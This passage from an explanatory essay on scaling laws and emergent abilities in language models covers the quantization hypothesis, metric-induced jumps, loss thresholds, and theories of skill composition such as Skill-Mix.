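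Token losses in the Pythia models didn't separate cleanly into the two values that the simplest version of the theory predicts, high before the network learns the relevant quantum and low afterwards. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens. But most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the right token a probability of about 3% to 0.1%.

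The loss on some tokens dropped sharply from one model size to the next, but on most tokens it fell by smaller amounts at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, terms borrowed from genetics. A monogenic token depends on one quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, while a polygenic token depends on several quanta, each of which lowers the loss a little when the network learns it.

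The distinction also applies to whole tasks. If the quanta that a benchmark needs are close together on the list, scores should jump when models reach that part of it, and if they are far apart, scores should rise gradually. This would explain why Wei and Bommasani saw some abilities improve suddenly while others improved predictably. To predict which pattern a benchmark will follow, though, a forecaster would have to know which quanta it needs and where they are on the list.

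### Finding quanta by clustering gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify quanta directly. They reasoned that if a network uses the same internal machinery to predict two tokens, the gradients of the loss on those tokens should point in similar directions. They computed a gradient for each token, scaled it to length 1, measured the angle between every pair of gradients, and used these angles to group the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm.

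This takes a lot of computation, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model and to 10,000 tokens. They chose tokens that the model predicted almost perfectly, with a loss below 0.1 nats, and left out those it could have predicted by copying an earlier phrase. They then grouped the tokens into 400 clusters.

Many clusters, though not all, had a recognisable theme. One contained predictions of the next number in a numbered sequence, whatever that number was. Another contained predictions of a line break when the text reached the width of the lines above. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason. In a similar test on a model trained on children's stories, one cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another seemed to involve picking the right noun when the story had already mentioned it.

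The cluster sizes give a rough test of the power law. A loss exponent of 0.083 implies that cluster size should be proportional to rank to the power −1.08. Between ranks 100 and 1,000 the researchers measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more, so the two slopes agree within the error. But a slope of −1.24 corresponds to an *α* of 0.24, about three times the value from the loss curve. On multitask parity, where the researchers had set the true slope to −1.4, the method gave about −1.1. The result is compatible with the theory, but also with quite different values of *α*.

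### A joint law for limited data

Stronger support for the quantization model's arithmetic comes from training on limited text. Developers who run out of fresh text can train on the same text repeatedly. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of unique text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens. They tuned the training settings separately for each of the 20 combinations.

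Hoffmann's formula adds one term for size and one for data, so it implies that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. In the experiment, the loss fell more for the larger models. The quantization model also implies this result, because a small network doesn't have the capacity for the extra quanta that a larger one could learn from more text.

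The law that Xu's team tested draws on Michaud's 2026 essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*. With *U* for the number of unique tokens, it reads

$$L(N,U) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{U^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The expression in brackets is one over the number of quanta the network learns. With unlimited text, the second term vanishes and the loss falls as *N* to the power −*α*. With an unlimited network, the first term vanishes and the exponent for data is *α*/(1 + *α*), as in the 2023 derivation.

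This law has four fitted constants and Hoffmann's formula has five, yet the law's typical error on the 20 losses was 0.013, compared with 0.027 for Hoffmann's. Xu and colleagues then added a constant for how abruptly a network goes from being limited by its number of parameters to being limited by the amount of text. The resulting law, SoftQ, reduced the error to 0.008. They also fitted each law to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the losses at 400 million. The typical errors were 0.031 for Hoffmann's formula, 0.015 for the quanta law and 0.006 for SoftQ.

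The fitted constants are much less stable than the predictions. SoftQ gives *α* = 0.14 on Xu's runs and 0.59 on a second set of runs from another group. When Xu's team left out the 400-million-token runs, the fitted floor *E* fell to practically zero, which taken literally would mean that text is perfectly predictable. A law can interpolate well between training runs without telling anyone the true value of *α*, and the parameter forecast for a rarer skill depends on that value:

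| Where *α* comes from | *α* | Extra parameters for a skill ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia loss curve (Michaud and colleagues) | 0.083 | 8.4 times |
| SoftQ on Xu's own runs (Xu and colleagues) | 0.14 | 7.5 times |
| Parameter term in Hoffmann's original fit | 0.34 | 5.6 times |
| SoftQ on the second set of runs (Xu and colleagues) | 0.59 | 4.3 times |

The models are small, and the experiment measured loss, not skills. A good fit supports the claim that size and data limit the same quantity, but it does not show whether that quantity consists of discrete pieces.

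### Objections

In their 2023 paper, Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Pythia's predictions improved gradually on most tokens, which fits the theory only if several quanta contribute to predicting each of those tokens. They conceded that it could be simpler to treat learning as smooth.

Even the sharp drops might not be evidence of quanta. The comparison had only one training run at each model size, so a sudden improvement on a particular token could be due to chance, as in the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues. If the loss on such a token, averaged over several runs at each size, fell smoothly as models grew, the drop would not mark a fixed place on the list.

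The refitted Chinchilla exponents are a more quantitative problem for the quantization model, which requires the data exponent to equal *α*/(*α* + 1), where *α* is the parameter exponent. Hoffmann's original fit gave 0.339 for parameters and 0.285 for data. The data exponent was above the predicted 0.253 but still below the parameter exponent, as the model requires. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the colours in a published plot and repeated the fit. It found 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of about 0.02, whereas the model predicts 0.258 for data. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early.

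With the new numbers, the predicted data exponent is 0.258, about five standard errors below the fitted one. The fitted data exponent is now slightly larger than the parameter exponent, which the simple model does not allow. Michaud's team had compared exponents from a range of earlier studies and found them too messy to settle whether the prediction holds. The refit is cleaner, but it still assumes Hoffmann's additive formula, which Xu's experiments contradict when text is scarce.

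One defence of the model is to drop the assumption that all quanta take up the same number of parameters. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) does this. If the *k*-th quantum takes up parameters in proportion to *k* to the power *δ*, the parameter exponent becomes *α*/(1 + *δ*), while the data exponent stays at *α*/(1 + *α*) as long as each quantum still needs the same number of examples. Both of Epoch's exponents then fit exactly, with *α* = 0.58 and *δ* = 0.66. Rarer skills would take up more parameters, which could be true. But two free constants can match many pairs of exponents. The forecast also changes a great deal, because a skill ten times rarer would now need about 11 times the parameters instead of 5.6.

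This flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If a token improves smoothly, a defender can say that several quanta contribute to it, and if the exponents disagree, that quanta differ in the resources they require. There is no agreed way to identify a quantum independently of the jump it is supposed to explain, so it is hard to think of a single experiment on a language model that would force a defender to abandon the hypothesis.

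### A weaker version

One can keep much of the theory without the claim that each skill is all or nothing. Suppose that the loss on tokens that need skill *k* falls gradually, along any curve *g* that depends only on how many useful examples the network has seen, *D p*ₖ. Leaving out constants, the loss above the floor is then

$$\int k^{-(\alpha+1)}\, g\!\left(D\,k^{-(\alpha+1)}\right)dk$$

Substituting *k* = *D* to the power 1/(*α* + 1), times a new variable *u*, turns this into

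$$D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)} \int u^{-(\alpha+1)}\, g\!\left(u^{-(\alpha+1)}\right)du$$

The integral no longer contains *D*. It is finite as long as *g* falls fast enough for common skills, and the exponent is then the same as for sudden learning. The exactly solved model of Nam and colleagues is one example of gradual learning, since its skills grow along smooth S-curves.

This weaker version still assumes that text calls for many separate skills, that networks learn the common ones first, and that skill frequencies follow a power law. These assumptions are enough to derive the scaling law in data, and they are consistent with the observation that most tokens improve smoothly. However, this version no longer implies any jumps. Whether an ability appears suddenly depends on the shape of *g* and on how the ability combines its skills. Because the scaling law follows without discrete skills, a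 power law in the loss isn't evidence that skills are discrete, however well it fits.

### What a forecast would need

Michaud and colleagues concluded from their model that future capabilities could be forecast if someone could estimate how often a skill would benefit prediction in the training text. The forecast starts from a skill that models trained with a given recipe are known to learn at a certain amount of data. Multiplying that amount by the ratio of the known skill's use frequency to the new skill's gives the data needed for the new skill. The known skill is necessary for calibration because nobody knows *τ*, the number of examples a network needs to learn a skill.

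Measuring the frequency of a skill that no model has yet learned is the difficult part. Clustering gradients can't do it, because the method works only on tokens that the model already predicts well. The method would also need far more text. With *α* = 0.34, even the thousandth quantum helps on only one token in 37,000, so a sample of 10,000 tokens would usually contain no example of it.

A skill's use frequency is the share of tokens on which it improves prediction, which differs from the share of text that looks like the skill. For three-digit addition, a search for strings such as "217 + 385 = 602" would miss invoices, tables and sports scores where addition helps but no plus sign appears. It could also include sums that the network has memorised, where addition does not help. Addition may also consist of several quanta, such as lining up digits and carrying, each with its own frequency.

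Working backwards from the scale at which a capability appeared to how often it is used is easier. GPT-3 needed about 13 times as many parameters for longer sums as for three-digit ones. If each skill were one quantum, with *α* = 0.34 and size as the only limit, longer sums would have to come up about 33 times less often. That ratio is plausible, but so are 10 and 100, and with those ratios longer sums would have appeared at about 72 billion or 400 billion parameters instead of 175 billion.

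Even if someone could measure a quantum's frequency, that might not be enough to predict when a network will learn it. According to Minniti and colleagues, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and the difficulty depends on which other quanta the network already has. They tested this on hierarchical parity problems whose frequencies they set themselves. The parameter exponents came within 6% of the predictions and the data exponents within 10% to 27%. They have not tested it on natural language, where a forecaster would have to estimate the difficulty of an unlearned skill as well as its frequency.

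## Jumps produced by the choice of metric

The parity and quantization models explain a jump by a change inside the network, but a jump can also come from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a ten-token answer and gives a point only when all ten tokens are right, and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its expected score is *p* to the tenth power, which is 0.1% at *p* = 0.5, 35% at 0.9, and 90% at 0.99. Someone who looks only at the scores could conclude that the model suddenly learned the task, although its accuracy on single tokens rose gradually.

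Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the choice of metric accounts for the apparent jumps in many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued. They accepted that large models can do things that small ones can't, but disputed that the change is sharp and unpredictable.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Suppose that the loss per token on some task falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*, with constants *c* and *a*. The probability of the right token is the exponential of minus the loss, so for an answer of *L* tokens

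$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L = \exp\!\left(-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-a}\right)$$

Schaeffer and colleagues used the power law only as an illustration, and they admit that the errors are not really independent. For instance, one missed carry in a sum can make several digits wrong.

In this formula, a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models without changing its shape on a logarithmic axis. The steepness depends only on *a*. To go from a score of 10% to 90%, the loss must fall 22-fold, which takes 22 times the parameters if *a* = 1. If *a* were 0.076, the exponent that Kaplan's team fitted to the average loss on text, it would take more than 10¹⁷ times the parameters, so no jump would ever be observed.

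GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, fit the formula if *a* is about 0.93. The same curve gives roughly 0.6% at 6 billion, consistent with the smaller models' scores of under 1%. A smooth curve can therefore account for this famous jump, but only if the loss on sums fell with an exponent about twelve times that of the average loss. The argument relies on this steep fall but doesn't explain it.

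### Scores too low to register

All-or-nothing scoring is more misleading when the test is short. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right would score zero on about nine out of ten of these tests. On 10,000 questions it would get about ten right, which for ten-digit answers is far better than guessing. Researchers also tend to have few large models to test, so there is almost no data on the steep part of the curve.

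Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's interface, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. The researchers scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers showed the usual jump. Under token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the models improved gradually with size. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if each token is correct with probability *p* and an answer of *L* tokens with probability *p* to the power *L*.

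However, four models are too few to establish the shape of a curve. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and most of the rise on exact match happened somewhere in that gap. The result about test size is stronger, because a forecaster can use a score of 0.1% but not a score of zero.

### Which metrics show jumps

If jumps were a property of tasks, they should appear under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for them in the published results of BIG-Bench, using a measure of sharpness that divides the overall change in a model family's score by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. At most five of the 39 metrics showed signs of a jump on any task. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps Jason Wei had labelled by hand occurred under two metrics, Multiple Choice Grade and Exact String Match. Multiple Choice Grade is 1 if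 the model gives its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. Exact String Match is 1 only if the output matches the target exactly.

The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench scores use those two metrics, since more jumps will appear under a widely used metric whatever its shape. This is less of a concern because BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, so a jump could have appeared under another. Chance may also have produced some of the jumps, since about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give close to 90,000 curves (Schaeffer's team put the number at about a million).

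"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored individual tasks for Google's LaMDA, because its outputs were available. On the tasks where LaMDA's performance had jumped under Multiple Choice Grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), added up over the options, so lower is better.

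Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. In networks trained to compress and rebuild small photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff, and for some cutoffs the share of rebuilt images rose sharply at a certain network size. Transformers that labelled handwritten characters improved steadily on single characters, but their scores jumped when every character in a short sequence had to be right. A third test, with handwritten digits and an older type of image network, had the same result. These tests show that a metric can turn smooth improvement into a jump, but because the researchers chose the metrics for that purpose, the results can't be used to estimate how many of the jumps in language models arose this way.

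### Partial credit for what?

A smooth metric is only useful if its value tracks progress on the task. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) object in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* that token edit distance ignores the structure of arithmetic. For 10 + 11, the answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit and get the same score, though 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. A network that adds each column separately and never carries will always get the last digit right, and often others too, so its edit distance would improve well before it had learned to add.

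One could try to repair the metric by weighting the digits, but a network can get the size of an answer about right without adding, so closeness to the true sum isn't an ideal measure of progress either. Giving partial credit always requires some theory of which steps lead to the skill. Most people could agree on one for addition, but it is much less obvious what would count as half an answer when the task is to write a working program or find a flaw in a proof.

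According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Wei replied that the earlier findings of emergence were sound, because for abilities like arithmetic only the right answer matters. I think he is right about usefulness, but he concedes much of the critics' point that the jumps are less surprising than they seemed.

A calculator that gets most of the digits right is useless, but whether anyone could have predicted the working calculator is a separate question.

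### When every option becomes more likely

On multiple-choice tests, the natural smooth metric is the probability that the model gives to the right option. This probability can rise a lot without the model getting any better at the questions. Suppose that a small model spreads a total probability of 1% evenly over the four letters A to D and puts the rest on words that aren't answers. A larger model has learned that a letter comes next and spreads 100% evenly over the four letters. The probability of the right option rises a hundredfold, from 0.25% to 25%, even though both models are guessing.

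In the appendix to their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues showed that on several tasks the probabilities of the right and wrong answers rose together as models grew, and accuracy changed only when the two separated. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), which followed models of up to 175 billion parameters through training, likewise links better performance to a gradual divergence between the likelihoods of correct and incorrect options.

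The Brier score has a related weakness, which *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses to challenge the LaMDA result. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always answers A with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so the score can halve without the model getting any better at answering. Only values below 0.75 are evidence that a model can tell the options apart.

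Du and colleagues then went back to the four LaMDA tasks. They inferred from the low values that Schaeffer's team had divided the score by the number of options, which puts the guessing level at 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and 0.16 for five. On that assumption, only the largest LaMDA did better than guessing, so the smooth improvement among the smaller models was mostly from worse than the guessing level to about that level.

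### A threshold in the loss

Du's team also trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Checkpoints with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whichever model they came from. The scores of another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, mostly fell on the same curves.

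On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the GSM8K school maths problems in English and in Chinese. For MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers repeated the analysis with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. They scored the maths problems only by exact match on the final answer, so the objection of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo still applies to those results.

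Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the result is good evidence for a long flat stretch that a change of metric doesn't remove, and weaker evidence for a sudden jump. It is odd that exams in two languages and maths problems share one threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that these tests are harder than the other eight, which would explain why improvement starts late better than why it starts at the same point on all of them.

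If the threshold loss *η* is known, a scaling law turns it into a model size. For a fixed amount of text,

$$N \ge N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

where *L*∞ is the floor of the loss and *N*₀ and *α* are fitted constants. The estimate is sensitive to errors in *η*. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 and no floor, putting the threshold 5% too low makes the required model almost twice as large.

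This could work as a forecast in some cases. Since the 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed the threshold after enough training, a developer could find a threshold by training a small model on a lot of text, then calculate when a larger model on a shorter run would reach it. The method would not help with abilities that need a lower loss than any small model can reach, which are the ones that worry people most. The threshold of 2.2 is also specific to Du's text and tokens. The relation between loss and score has exceptions too. When the researchers read values off the published curves of Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, most points fell on one line, but the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss early in training.

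### Why scores stayed hard to predict

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues recommended continuous metrics for forecasting. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reported that using continuous metrics was not enough for multiple choice. The study covered five open model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, the researchers measured how closely a family's score followed training compute at each stage of the calculation that turns probabilities into accuracy.

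The calculation starts from the log-probability of the right option among all possible tokens. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 at this stage. Taking the exponential makes no difference to rank correlations. Next, the probability of the right option is divided by the total probability of the available options:

$$p^{\text{choices}}(\text{right}) = \frac{p(\text{right})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

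After this step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the result to a Brier score changed little, and converting it to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

The division makes accuracy harder to forecast because the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but incorrectly if all 0.6 goes to one of them. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probability of the most probable wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, so a scaling law for wrong answers may be possible. But for a given probability on the right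 option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

These errors also need not cancel over a whole benchmark. Shifting probability between wrong options matters only if one of them is close to beating the right answer, so gains on some questions don't automatically offset losses on others. The study does leave some room for optimism, because forecasters usually want the average score, which can be steadier than results on individual questions. But even the 90% figure shows only modest predictability, because a high correlation means that the probability rises with compute and doesn't show how much higher it will be in a model ten times larger.

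### A real change inside the network

Michaud, who led the work on the quantization model, interprets the multiple-choice curves differently in the 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis. In this interpretation, the network has acquired a new mechanism at the point where the probabilities of right and wrong answers separate. The earlier rise in all the probabilities could come from something more basic it learned first, such as the form an answer takes.

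Both explanations fit the same accuracy curve, but they differ on the models below the jump. If the metric is responsible, the probability of the right option relative to the wrong ones should already be rising in small models, and a large enough test should detect it. If small models lack a mechanism, that relative probability should stay flat until the mechanism forms. GPT-3's arithmetic looks more like the first case, since even the smallest model scored above chance, and MMLU in Du's experiment looks more like the second. A mixture is quite possible. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves called the quanta hypothesis very interesting, and wrote that some abilities might appear abruptly while others seem to jump because of the metric.

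The steep loss curve on sums also fits a mixture of a change in the network and an effect of the scoring rule. The *p* to the power *L* formula can turn a steep fall in the loss into a jump, but it doesn't explain why the loss falls so much faster on three-digit sums than on ordinary text. Learning to carry would explain the difference. In that case, rescoring the answers would make the curve gentler, but it would not rule out a change inside the network.

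According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, metric choice explains some of the reported jumps, but researchers have also seen sharp transitions during training in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change suddenly at the same point in training. This is hard to explain by one badly chosen metric. However, these measures are statistics of language, not scores on a task, and a sudden change while one small model trains is quite different from an ability that appears between one large model and the next.

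### From smooth metrics to whole tasks

A smooth metric is better for extrapolation than a score stuck at zero. If a careful test had put GPT-3's addition score at 6 billion parameters between 0.1% and 0.9%, fitting the *p* to the power *L* formula to that score and the 8% at 13 billion would have given a forecast of 73% to 92% at 175 billion. The actual score was 80%. A forecaster with a few thousand test questions could have predicted this score fairly well, provided that the curve had no break in it.

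The forecast gets worse as tasks get longer. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that succeeds at 98% of steps completes 13% of tasks. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.5% it completes 61%. So a forecast of a 1% error rate per step that could be off by a factor of two in either direction can't distinguish a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. Real tasks don't fit this calculation exactly, because a model may notice and correct a mistake, or make an early one that ruins everything after it.

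Users and safety teams mostly care about the whole task. A program that almost runs is of little use, and a safety team needs to know at what scale a model could carry out an attack from start to finish. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that the nonlinear metric is the one that matters for general capabilities, and that it is unclear whether anyone can predict it from the linear one. One workaround is to keep only the questions that every model gets right at least once in many attempts, so that forecasters have nonzero scores to extrapolate. But this excludes any task that today's models never complete. Some metrics, including pass rates on code, have no straightforward smooth substitute.

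The same DeepMind document raises the possibility of hindsight bias, since researchers may identify the right linear metric only after seeing the jump on the natural one. Token edit distance fits this description, because Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo applied it to arithmetic about three years after GPT-3 learned to add. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that their paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that in this sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

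## Abilities built from combinations of skills

Many tasks need several skills at once. To work out a restaurant bill from a written description, a model has to find the prices, add them up and apply a percentage, and a mistake in any step can make the answer wrong. Models can therefore become good at the whole task later than at its parts, and improve at it more steeply. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to derive from the scaling laws alone how competence at combinations of skills grows, without analysing what happens inside a network during training.

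### Text pieces and skills

Their theory divides text into pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long, and assumes that understanding a piece takes *k* skills from a long list. The theory represents this as a graph, with lines connecting each piece to the *k* skills it needs. The main assumption is that each piece's skills are drawn independently at random from the whole list. The skills don't have to be identified, but there must be far more pieces than skills.

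Arora and Goyal use an example that the computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To see that "they" means the councilmen, a reader must resolve a pronoun, follow the word "because" and know something about demonstrations. Another sentence with an ambiguous pronoun would call for different knowledge, so Arora and Goyal thought it reasonable to draw the lines between texts and skills at random.

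Arora and Goyal connect understanding to loss through the excess loss, the part above the floor *E* in Hoffmann's formula. Suppose the question "Who feared violence?" follows the sentence, and a model gives the councilmen and the demonstrators 50% each. Its loss is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and all of it is excess because human readers answer with certainty. Arora and Goyal assume that multiple-choice questions like this can test the understanding of any piece of text, and that the average loss on them stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of the excess loss on ordinary text. They prove a much weaker result. For every position in a text, there is an artificial question, about which of two word lists contains the next word, that the model will rarely get wrong if its excess loss there is small.

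A piece counts as failed if the total loss on its questions is at least 1/2. When the average loss per piece is *δ*, at most a share *θ* = 2*δ* of the pieces can fail. The model's competence at a skill is the share of pieces requiring that skill that it does not fail. A failed piece lowers competence at all *k* of its skills, even if only one of them caused the failure.

### How far errors can concentrate

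If a model fails 5% of the pieces, the average skill has a failure rate of 5% too, but the failures could pile up on a few skills. Simple averaging already limits this: if more than a fifth of the skills had failure rates above 25%, the average would exceed 5%. The theorem tightens the limit by using the randomness of the lines. In rearranged form, its condition is

$$k\,\theta\,D(\alpha\beta\,\|\,\alpha) > H(\theta), \qquad D(q\,\|\,\alpha) = q\log_2\frac{q}{\alpha} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-\alpha}$$

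where *H*(*θ*) = −*θ* log₂ *θ* − (1 − *θ*) log₂(1 − *θ*). Whenever the condition holds, at least a share 1 − *α* of the skills have failure rates of at most *βθ*.

The two sides of the condition come from a counting argument. With *M* pieces, there are about 2 to the power *H*(*θ*)*M* ways to choose which ones fail. For any one choice, and any one group containing a share *α* of the skills, random lines would send about a share *α* of the failed pieces' lines to that group. The chance that they send a share *αβ* instead is about 2 to the power −*kθDM*. When the condition holds, this chance shrinks faster than the number of choices grows, so almost certainly no choice of failures is that lopsided. The argument covers every possible set of failures, so it doesn't require knowing which pieces a trained network gets wrong.

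With *k* = 8 skills per piece, *θ* = 0.05 and *α* = 0.2, *H*(0.05) is 0.286 and *kθ* is 0.4, so *D* must exceed 0.716. This happens once *αβ* passes about 0.66, so the worst fifth of the skills can receive at most about 66% of the failed pieces' lines. That gives *β* = 3.3 and *βθ* = 0.165, so at least 80% of the skills have a failure rate of at most 16.5%, compared with 25% from averaging alone. The limit is 21% with four skills per piece and 13% with sixteen. Arora and Goyal infer that text mixing more skills, such as college textbooks, should teach more at a given loss than primary-school text.

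### Pairs, fours and eights

Suppose that scaling halves the loss, so that only 2.5% of the pieces fail. Joining the pieces at random, two at a time, gives combined pieces that fail if either half does, so at most 5% of them fail. Each combined piece needs 16 skills, which make eight pairs. If every possible pair counts as one composite skill, the same calculation as before shows that at least 80% of pairs have a failure rate of at most 16.5%. In general, dividing the loss by *m* gives sets of *m* skills the guarantee that single skills had before.

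Under Hoffmann's original exponents, increasing both parameters and training text tenfold roughly halves the excess loss. The guarantee covers pairs of skills after one such step, sets of four after two, and sets of eight after three. Each step takes about 100 times the training compute, so reaching sets of eight takes about a million times the compute. The guarantee is a lower limit on competence, so real models could improve faster.

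With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ordered sequences of eight, far more than any corpus could contain. If Arora and Goyal's theory is right, a large enough model will handle most combinations that never occurred in its training text. Competence grows gradually in their theory, which they call "slow emergence", and their theorem does not predict sudden jumps in ability.

### Multiplying the parts

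In a different account from the same year, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) proposed that success at a combined task is roughly the product of success at its parts. The combined score therefore does rise steeply, after staying low while the parts improve.

The rule has the same form as the exact-match formula, but its factors are skills instead of tokens. An evaluator can test each skill separately in a smaller model. The skills may improve at different rates, and then the slowest one largely determines when the combination starts to work.

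Okawa's team added a toy model of timing. If a network learns each of *n* skills with probability *p* per training step, independently and without forgetting, the probability that it has all of them after *t* steps is

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With *p* = 1%, a single skill has a 50% chance of being learned after 69 steps, a full set of ten after 269 and a full set of a hundred after 495. The delay grows only logarithmically with the set size *n*. The probability of having the full set also rises more steeply for larger sets when training steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis. For a single skill, it goes from 10% to 90% between about steps 10 and 229, a 22-fold increase in training. For a set of ten, it does so between steps 157 and 454, less than a threefold increase.

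Okawa and colleagues trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on images of circles or triangles, in red or blue, large or small. The training set contained large red circles and the three kinds of object that differ from them in one property. They tested whether the model could also draw the four kinds left out. The model produced rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but coloured nearly everything red until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it could draw blue objects that differed from a training example in one property. Small blue triangles, which differ from every training example in at least two properties, appeared suddenly around the fortieth.

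Multiplication partly explains this result. The researchers defined accuracy as the product of three probabilities, one each for shape, colour and size, so it was bound to lag behind their average, which rose smoothly. But the colour probability also rose late, which held the product down. The delay in learning colour therefore contributed at least as much to the jump as the multiplication did.

Skills can also fail to combine in this setup. In another training set, "small" occurred only with blue triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles, and further training on new examples didn't fix this. On photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties, the order of learning held only partly.

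### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), including Arora and Goyal, built *Skill-Mix*, a test of combining skills inspired by the theory. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring Q from P and "if P then Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. The test picks *k* skills and a topic at random and asks for a text on that topic of at most *k* − 1 sentences that shows all the skills. The researchers needed more than seven minutes per question when they tried it themselves with four skills.

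GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers spot-checked the grades. Each model had three tries at each of 100 combinations, and its best try counted. The shares with full marks were:

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
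| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

GPT-4's results support the claim about novelty. Yu and colleagues used the frequency of the skills and topics in a large web corpus to estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers combined skills and a topic that had never occurred together in training text.

The theory's rate of growth is harder to check. A model at ten times the scale should be at least as good with four skills as the smaller one was with two. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 got full marks on none of its four-skill questions, while the 7-billion model got full marks on 5% of its two-skill questions. When LLaMA-2 70B graded the answers instead, the larger model scored 40% and the smaller one 53%. The larger model did worse in both comparisons, contrary to the prediction, but this doesn't refute the theorem. The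 LLaMA-2 models shared one training set, so only their size grew, and their excess loss may not have halved as the prediction assumes. The theorem also concerns questions about ordinary text, whereas Skill-Mix asks models to write text that combines specified skills.

The theory implies that models learn combinations containing common skills sooner. Removing the 17 most common skills from a stricter version of the test lowered GPT-4's score with five skills from 24% to 12%, but slightly raised its scores with two to four skills.

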